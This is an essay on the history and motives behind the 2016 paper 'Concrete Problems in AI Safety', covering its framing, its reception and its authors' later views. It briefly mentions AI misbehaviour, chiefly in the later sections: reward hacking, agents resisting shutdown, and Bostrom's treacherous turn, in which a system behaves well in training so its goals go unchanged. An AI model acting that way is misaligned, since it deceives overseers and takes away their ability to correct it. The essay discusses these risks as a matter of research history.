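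It is hard to tell how much of the announcement's tone came from Olah's opinion of the earlier literature and how much from how Google usually talked about AI. A blog post has less room for qualifications than a paper, and Google had a commercial interest in sounding calm. Eric Schmidt, the chairman of its parent company, used similar language that year. He conceded that doomsday scenarios deserved "thoughtful consideration" but wrote that excitement about AI's possibilities far outweighed "the hypothetical, long-term concerns", as quoted in The Robot Report.

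### Imprecise, or off-putting?

The methodological reason to avoid extreme scenarios is that people who discuss them tend to reason imprecisely. The strategic reason is that the scenarios drive away people whose help would be useful. A sufficiently exact account of superintelligence would meet the first objection, but it may not win over researchers who find the subject embarrassing.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gives only a methodological reason for choosing concrete failures, and it is a fairly good one. A small simulation can settle a disagreement about whether a robot will knock over a vase, but nobody in 2016 could measure how quickly an AI might improve itself.

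But work on a remote subject can still be precise. Russell's point about n and k is at least as precise as the story of the cleaning robot, and it applies to systems of any capability. MIRI's theorems were also precise, whatever their relevance. Olah's description fits newspaper articles about killer robots better than it fits the technical work that "Concrete Problems" cited. The methodological reason therefore supports choosing testable examples, but it doesn't justify dismissing most of the earlier discussion.

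The strategic reason, avoiding stigma, appears outside "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", for instance in Steinhardt's 2014 advice to leave out controversial claims. Amodei and colleagues may also have had it in mind when they wrote "productively", since a discussion can be unproductive either because the reasoning is poor or because many readers have stopped listening.

The two reasons amount to the same thing for a listener like Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI and objected mainly to vagueness. More precision would remove both the fault in the argument and his reason for ignoring it. Ng thought the whole subject was premature, so a more exact description of superintelligence would probably not have interested him, but a paper about cleaning robots might have.

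### Karnofsky's fear of alarm

Karnofsky had another strategic reason for caution. In his May 2016 post, he warned that raising the profile of AI risk could lead to crude or inaccurate media coverage, and he believed it already had to some degree. Such coverage could lead governments to regulate AI too early, and many researchers who opposed the regulation might then become hostile to any discussion of risk. Alarm could therefore alienate the researchers he most needed to work on safety.

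He thought regulation would probably be unhelpful or even counterproductive then. It might slow down systems that posed few risks and did a lot of good, or drive research underground or abroad. He was even willing to fund analysts who would argue against regulation in the foreseeable future.

He gave little evidence for this chain of events. Ng's complaint about policy makers chasing a phantom supports the last part, since an influential researcher already resented the effect of alarm on governments. But Ng was complaining about wasted resources, not regulation, and one researcher's irritation does not show that a whole field would turn hostile. Karnofsky also thought that premature regulation was already a risk, so keeping quiet would not have removed it.

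He still discussed the danger publicly, and the same post says that an accident with transformative AI could be a global catastrophe. But he wanted the discussion to be nuanced and leading researchers to be involved early. He feared that if funders promoted lines of research without those researchers' support, people would take all work on risk less seriously. "Concrete Problems" suited both aims. Its examples, such as a cleaning robot sticking a mop in an electrical outlet, were unlikely to cause panic, and several of its authors worked at leading laboratories.

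In their conclusion, Amodei and colleagues warned that even small accidents could lead to "a justified loss of trust in automated systems". On this view, AI's reputation is at risk from systems that fail rather than from talk of superintelligence, and researchers can protect it by studying the failures openly. Amodei and colleagues did not mention regulation when they explained why they avoided extreme scenarios.

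### How people received the paper

In the August interview, Amodei told Baum that the press, AI researchers and people worried about long-term risk had all responded positively to the paper. He was a little surprised that the media had understood it so well, and pleased that they had not written "alarmist" stories about Terminator robots. His surprise suggests that he had been aware of the risk of such coverage, but it doesn't show that he chose the problems to avoid it.

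The headlines were friendly, but much of their appeal came from the contrast with superintelligence. WIRED's headline, which Perlongo (2016) repeated on the robotics site Robohub, was *Forget Doomsday AI—Google Is Worried about Housekeeping Bots Gone Bad*. Engadget's *Google's AI fears are adorably mundane, for now* (2016) was affectionate and slightly condescending. Crowe (2016), in *Google's Top 5 AI Safety Concerns*, contrasted the paper with "doom-and-gloom conversations" and quoted Olah's remark about speculation. Amodei and colleagues had written that people could discuss accidents without invoking doomsday. Readers who saw only the headlines could easily conclude that Google's experts had investigated doomsday and found nothing to worry about.

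Amodei's best evidence that sceptics liked the paper was a quotation from Etzioni, "These are the right people asking the right questions." Amodei quoted the June 2016 MIT Technology Review article almost exactly but left out what followed, "As for the right answers—time will tell." Etzioni thought the problems were specific enough to allow real research, but he said it was still unclear whether the experiments would be useful in practice.

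Etzioni's opinion of superintelligence did not change either. Later in 2016 he published a survey of established researchers who had been named fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 fellows replied, a response rate of 41%. None expected superintelligence in the next 10 years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% expected it in more than 25 years, and 25% said it would never arrive. Etzioni argued that anything more than 25 years away was beyond the foreseeable horizon, so he concluded that most experts did not see superintelligence as a threat.

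Allan Dafoe, a co-author of the survey by Grace and colleagues, replied with Russell in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Russell himself had chosen "more than 25 years". They pointed out that a forecast of when something will happen doesn't show how dangerous it will be, and that Etzioni could just as well have reported that 75% of experts thought superintelligence was inevitable. They were right about the logic. The paper had only limited success with Etzioni, who accepted research on reward hacking and side effects but continued to argue in public against the concern that had led some people to that research.

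That result would have satisfied anyone who wanted more work on the five problems. But the concrete problems had not led Etzioni to worry about superintelligence, at least in the first few months, which would have disappointed anyone who hoped they would gradually persuade sceptics.

People who worried about the long term also welcomed the paper. In *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*, published on the Future of Life Institute's website, Krakovna (2016) called it a milestone. She described the problems as relevant to both near-term and long-term safety, "from cleaning robots to higher-stakes applications". She was not a neutral judge, since she had given the authors detailed feedback on the paper, but she read it quite differently from the headline writers. Baum admired the paper for appealing to both sides, and called it "the sort of clever solution that we need". Amodei answered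 Baum's next question without saying whether the appeal was deliberate.

### Did the distance hide a larger concern?

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" could be criticized as misleading. Some of its authors took the risks of very powerful AI seriously, and Amodei said two months after it appeared that its five problems could lead to Bostrom's scenarios in a system more capable than humans. A reader might feel that the authors had recruited her to help prevent a catastrophe while describing accidents as minor as a robot breaking a vase.

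"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is itself a fair defence against the charge of concealment, because it includes passages and acknowledgements that authors hiding an interest in advanced AI would have left out. Its first paragraph mentions concerns about "the longer-term implications of powerful AI" and cites Bostrom's book. The section on side effects discusses how to keep an agent from stopping people who want to shut it down, and calls this an interesting problem in its own right. The paper says its empirical approach should be useful against both short-term and long-term risks. Its conclusion says that the risk of "larger accidents" is harder to gauge than that of small ones, but that it is prudent to develop an approach to safety that will stay relevant as systems become more powerful. The paper also thanks Karnofsky, Dewey and MIRI's Jessica Taylor by name, and discloses Christiano's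 grant from the Future of Life Institute.

A milder version of the complaint is harder to answer. "Larger accidents" could mean a blackout or the end of humanity, and the paper doesn't indicate which the authors had in mind or how likely they thought it was. They may have disagreed, and a joint paper has to stick to what all its authors accept, but the wording still understated the views of at least some of them.

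How much readers learned about the larger concern also depended on where they found the paper. Three days after its release, Karnofsky added a link to it in his May post, directly under the claim that technical work could reduce accident risks, so readers who followed the link had just read about a possible global catastrophe. Those who came from Google's blog had instead read that earlier discussion was mostly speculation and that the problems were minor for now.

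## What the authors later said and did

Thirteen months after "Concrete Problems" appeared, Wiblin (2017) asked Dario Amodei why he had written it, and Amodei gave several reasons. The interview, *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, was for 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers with a large social impact.

He had known the AI safety community's work for a while and was unhappy with how its members phrased things. They discussed AGI (artificial general intelligence, a machine about as capable as a person in every area) in terms of its utility function and incentives, which he thought left many assumptions unstated and gave researchers nothing to act on. His work on speech recognition had taught him that neural networks were "very unevenly powerful". He wanted principles that would give at least statistical guarantees about a system's behaviour,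 instead of a separate fix for every car and drone, and very few people seemed to be working on that.

He had given Baum similar reasons in 2016, but his next reason was new. He thought most machine learning researchers either believed that AI safety was about machines rising up against their creators or worried that talking about it would feed that fear. He called this "a silly state of affairs" and wanted to show that people could make systems safer, and even do research that "ultimately points towards AGI", without preying on such fears.

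This is the most direct evidence that the stigma influenced Amodei, the paper's first author. If he had only wanted feedback from experiments, he would not have needed to care what his colleagues thought safety was about. But he also had a reason for leaving AGI out of the research that did not depend on his colleagues' views. Nobody could build an AGI yet, so researchers could not study one. He said the standard technique for studying a future subject is to find a "short term bridge" to it, meaning something conceptually similar that researchers can test now.

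Many people at OpenAI cared about safety in the long run but doubted that anyone could work on it yet. Amodei told Wiblin that he had been trying to change their minds with "Concrete Problems" and the 2017 paper on human preferences. Some readers were persuaded. Others called the work machine learning and could not see its connection to AGI, and his answer was to write another paper that made the connection clearer. He admitted that they might turn out to be right, but said he would still be "pretty happy" in that case, because he would have done some good machine learning, and safety work would have had to wait.

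So he did not think he was giving up much. He said machine learning was "so hot right now" that a safety researcher could easily move to something else. He also said he had been excited to write "Concrete Problems" because it was a chance to set a new direction instead of working on something that 200 other people would work on. The paper doesn't mention this reason, which is separate from wanting to win an audience and from any belief about experiments.

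### How Amodei ranked the risks

Amodei was sure that AGI would eventually arrive, and he thought a powerful one could in principle destroy humanity if people handled safety badly enough. He called this a "tail risk", disagreeing with people at places like MIRI who considered it the default outcome. He thought there was perhaps a better than even chance that the way to make AGI safe would become clear as it got closer. He compared safety research to installing a fire alarm, which is sensible even if there is never a fire.

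He also worried about ordinary unreliability. He said self-driving cars had been 99.9% safe for almost a decade but needed to be 99.999% safe. On those rough figures, engineers still had to cut failures a hundredfold, and an AGI would have to handle far more kinds of situation than a car does.

He therefore studied present failures because he wanted "a thread running from long term to short term", not because he thought they were the greater danger. Researchers would update their techniques as systems became more powerful. For distributional shift, his thread ran from the Google Photos error to an AGI trained in simulation and then deployed in the real world, nearly the case that Yudkowsky had put to him in 2013. He thought that powerful systems would almost certainly have some problems of their own, but he was much less confident that anyone could identify those in advance, so he preferred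 to start with the ones people could already see.

Amodei and his colleagues made a different choice in policy, spending more time on long-range questions, such as how companies and governments should cooperate when AGI is near, than on rules for self-driving cars. He conceded that these questions were less actionable, but few other people were thinking about them. Someone who cared only about tractability, or only about looking respectable, would probably have focused on the rules for self-driving cars.

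The interview has weaknesses as evidence. Amodei knew by then that the paper had succeeded, so he could easily have remembered the plan as clearer than it was. Many of Wiblin's listeners wanted to work on catastrophic risk, and Amodei was inviting them to apply to OpenAI, so he had a reason to stress the connection to AGI, just as Google had a reason to play it down on its blog. He also misremembered the paper as not discussing the transparency of neural networks, which it lists as a related problem. But he was consistent about experiments, since his "magic of empiricism" was the feedback loop he had described to Baum eleven months earlier. The Future of Life Institute's audience was similar to Wiblin's and also friendly, so this doesn't show that he said the same thing in private.

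### Olah and small pieces of large networks

In the 80,000 Hours interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks* (2021), Olah said he had no very confident view of the alignment problem. He had often realised in retrospect that he had been thinking about things the wrong way, and he believed that theorising about safety in advance "can really easily lead you astray". He preferred to study real systems and find out how they might be unsafe.

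His answer resembles the complaint in his Google post that earlier discussion was hypothetical and speculative, although he was not explaining the 2016 paper here. He had changed employers twice by 2021, so the resemblance makes it more likely that the post expressed his own belief about method and not just Google's preferred wording.

Olah's research involved a familiar compromise between what he could study and what mattered most. He took neural networks apart into circuits, small groups of connected units whose workings a person can follow in detail. The largest circuit that he and his colleagues had understood carefully had about 50,000 parameters, while the largest language models had hundreds of billions. Olah called this gap the main downside of the approach. He accepted it because neural networks are very easy to misunderstand, and with pieces that small he could check whether he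 was right.

His findings so far gave only partial support to the continuity premise. Networks with different designs and training data often developed the same circuits. But when his team examined CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions, they also found units unlike any they had seen. One responded to the colour yellow and to the written words "yellow" and "lemon".

Olah also hoped there might be "scaling laws for safety". If researchers plot a language model's error against its size, with logarithmic scales on both axes, the points fall on a surprisingly straight line. If some measure of safety changed as regularly, people could estimate how safe a model would be before anyone could build it. Steinhardt had recommended a sliding scale of difficulty in 2014, and such a law would quantify that scale. Researchers would still be guessing that the line stays straight beyond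 the largest model tested.

Olah had worked on visualising networks before he co-wrote "Concrete Problems", and he was still trying to see inside them five years later, although transparency was not one of the paper's five problems. This is good evidence that he had a lasting belief in experiments, but weaker evidence that he thought those five problems were the most important. His motive was partly aesthetic, since he found a future in which people understand their machines more beautiful than one in which the machines are merely safe. He also had a professional interest in favouring empirical study of large models, because he was helping to start Anthropic, a company that works on such models and their safety.

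### Steinhardt's second thoughts

In January 2022 Steinhardt, by then at Berkeley, began a series of blog posts on how to predict the risks of future systems. He contrasted an "Engineering" approach, which extrapolates from existing systems, with a "Philosophy" approach, which uses thought experiments about very advanced ones. He had started out mostly on the engineering side but now thought most machine learning researchers seriously underrated the philosophy approach.

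In *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different* (2022), he based his argument on four occasions in the history of machine learning when a change in quantity had produced a change in kind. Cheap storage made learning from data practical around 1995, and cheap computing made deep networks practical around 2015. In 2020 a large language model proved able to learn new tasks from a few examples. The fourth was the 2021 discovery of "grokking", in which a network that has apparently only memorised its training examples suddenly learns the general rule. He argued that if surprises are becoming more frequent, simply extending trends is "self-defeating", because the rise in surprises is itself a trend, and extending it implies that other trends will break. The argument rests on only four cases, and he acknowledged that his choice of them was probably biased towards recent ones.

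Grokking shows how an experiment can mislead. After 1,000 steps of training on certain mathematical problems, neural networks answered every training example correctly but almost no new ones. A sensible researcher would have stopped there and reported a failure. Performance on new examples rose abruptly at around 100,000 steps and was nearly perfect by a million.

Steinhardt continued to favor empirical evidence over philosophy. Replying to a reader, he guessed that most people in machine learning would rely 95% on empirical evidence and 5% on philosophy. He put himself at 70 to 30 "since I love data", but thought that 30 to 70 was also reasonable. In *Anchor Weights for ML* (2022), he gave weights to nine sources of insight about future systems. Existing machine learning got 4 (about 37% of the total), the study of complex systems got 3, thought experiments got 2 (about 19%), and the other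 six shared 1.7. He thought it indefensible to weight either existing machine learning or thought experiments five times as heavily as the other. One reader objected that such weights mean little without a specific question, since a future system might resemble humans in some ways and not in others. Steinhardt agreed that specific questions were better, but he thought the numbers revealed strong disagreements that people had left unstated.

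In 2013 he dismissed Yudkowsky's smile-maximising machine as extraordinarily dysfunctional, but in 2022 he took seriously a version of Bostrom's treacherous turn, in which a system behaves well during training so that nobody changes its goals. At first he found this crazy too, because it required long-term planning, which existing systems did badly. He later decided this was a poor reason to dismiss it, since new abilities can appear as systems grow. He doubted that events would follow the story exactly, but thought something like it could happen.

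Steinhardt also continued to defend experiments. He pointed to adversarial examples, small changes to an input that fool a neural network, which researchers discovered in 2013. As far as he knew, every neural network since then had been vulnerable to them, despite several large changes in how people built and trained networks.

Steinhardt's change of position suggests that he had recommended engineering examples in 2014 out of a real belief about method, which he now held less strongly. If he had only wanted to win people over, evidence about grokking would have given him no reason to reconsider. He also argued for his new position in front of machine learning researchers, who he thought had almost no sympathy for philosophy. A less flattering explanation is that by 2022 the subject had become respectable enough for him to admit what he had thought all along. His 2015 essay partly fits that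 explanation, because it already argued for extra precautions with advanced AI. But his remarks in the 2013 and 2014 transcripts do not fit it, because he told MIRI's staff directly that he found some of their central ideas unconvincing.

### The agenda of 2021

Steinhardt and Schulman co-wrote a successor to "Concrete Problems", *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021). It offered the machine learning community "a revised and expanded collection of concrete problems" and gave rather different reasons for working on them.

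In 2016, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" mainly argued that concrete problems allowed a more precise discussion. "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety", published in 2021, put more weight on urgency. It cited a report for the US Department of Defense which found that designers make about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety early in its development. It argued that methods for making ordinary software safe would not carry over to neural networks, and that competition would tempt companies to take shortcuts, as with Boeing's 737 MAX, whose two crashes killed 346 people. It also argued that a larger community of safety researchers would make safety cheaper for companies and give regulators solutions they could require. Karnofsky had made the case for building a field in 2016, but "Concrete Problems" had left it out.

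Hendrycks and colleagues also graded every problem from 1 to 3 for importance, neglectedness and tractability. Two of them had co-written the 2016 paper, so readers can see how they were willing to rate its problems five years later, although the old and new problem names match only approximately.

| Problem in 2016 | Closest problem in 2021 | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
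| Side effects | Unintended consequences | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Reward hacking | Proxy gaming | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Distributional shift: performing well | Black swans and tail risks | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Distributional shift: noticing it | Anomaly detection | 3 | 2 | 3 |

In 2016 the authors considered side effects one of five problems ready for experiments, but in 2021 the nearest equivalent got, surprisingly, the lowest grade for tractability. That grade meant that a large research effort would probably not be very fruitful yet, or that useful work would need far more capable systems. The two judgments don't strictly contradict each other, because the newer category also covers feedback loops and systems that seek power. Even so, the vase experiment seems to have been easier to propose than to build on. The grade also counts against the charge that these researchers only chose problems that were easy to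 study, because they kept this one on the list.

They were open about writing for a particular audience. In the part on risks from a system's surroundings, such as insecure software, they said they had focused on empirical research "as we expect most readers are technical ML researchers". Hendrycks, the lead author, gave more detail in the Alignment Newsletter. He wrote that they had avoided terms such as "AGI" to "prevent alienating readers", and had only hinted at the risk of human extinction or called it "permanent catastrophe". He also said they had used systems theory to explain one of the dangers because they expected others to find it more convincing. He wanted more than a third of machine learning researchers to work on safety, and planned to attract them "with interesting problems" and prestige instead of philosophical arguments.

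Hendrycks gave reasons for solving the problems that were separate from how they had been framed. In the same piece, he explained how each problem on the list related to extinction or a comparable disaster. Anomaly detection, for example, could help to catch an engineered microbe or a deceptive AI. Hendrycks and a co-author later covered many of the same areas for readers who already worried about such disasters. There they said that much of the academic audience would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk.

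Hendrycks's remarks in the newsletter are the frankest statement of a strategic reason by anyone connected with either agenda, but he had no part in writing the 2016 paper, and he spoke only for himself. He was also writing for readers of an alignment newsletter, who might have complained that the 2021 paper neglected the largest risks, and the best answer to that complaint was that the neglect was tactical. His remarks show that Schulman and Steinhardt were willing to sign a paper that he, as lead author, had toned down for its readers, but they don't show that either man had wanted to do the same in 2016, or that this was his main reason in 2021.

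### Who stayed with experiments

The authors went in several directions after they gained their standing. A critic could use these remarks to argue that the approach was only a bid for respectability, but if so, the authors should have lost interest in the concrete work once they had it, as the invented researcher Vera did.

Amodei kept working on safety for at least the first year, when it still involved some sacrifice. In July 2017 he and Christiano were the whole technical safety team at OpenAI, which had about 55 people, and a third member was due to start. He had also helped with Universe, a system that let agents play thousands of browser games, because he saw it as a place to study safety. He could train an agent on one racing game, move it to another and watch how it misbehaved. He told Wiblin that Universe had proved too awkward to use for machine learning and that OpenAI was already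 scaling it back. His work on Universe suggests that he wanted more than a respectable paper.

He also told Wiblin that he wanted to stay at OpenAI and keep doing research until AGI arrived. He later co-wrote the 2020 paper on the language model GPT-3, then left and became chief executive of Anthropic. This fits a view he had attributed to OpenAI, that people must be at the forefront of AI to make it safe. But Anthropic sells frontier models, so he now has a commercial reason to believe this. Anything he has said about 2016 since he took that job therefore needs more caution than what he said in 2017.

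Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, where he worked mainly on theory for a time. He had been writing about theoretical questions since before "Concrete Problems", and by 2022 he was complaining that people drifted towards whatever was most tractable. He may have thought that experiments had left the hardest questions untouched. His move also superficially resembles what Vera would have done, since he turned away from experiments after they had helped to make the subject acceptable. Theorists could find money and colleagues more easily by then, so the move was less difficult than it would have been in 2016. It suggests that he did not think a problem was worth choosing just because he could run an experiment on it.

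Steinhardt continued to do experimental work but did not keep to the problems listed in "Concrete Problems". The references in the 2021 agenda *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* include work he did with Hendrycks on robustness and on teaching models about human values. They also include a 2018 report he co-wrote with Amodei and others on the malicious use of AI, a subject "Concrete Problems" had excluded by definition. In 2015 he had recommended studying cyber-attacks, and the 2021 agenda has a section on them. "Concrete Problems" apparently left out malicious use in 2016 to limit the paper's scope, not because Steinhardt had lost interest in the subject.

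By 2021, staying in the field was no longer much of a sacrifice. Hendrycks wrote his agenda with the support of an Open Philanthropy fellowship, and such funding hardly existed when Steinhardt was a student. Later conduct therefore cannot show whether researchers stayed because they believed in the work or because it was a good job. It is least informative about Schulman, who signed both the 2016 and 2021 agendas and so endorsed the problems twice, but for reasons we can't infer from that. None of these later statements comes from Mané, and Amodei's memory of what "we" wanted in 2016 is weak evidence of Mané's own reasons.
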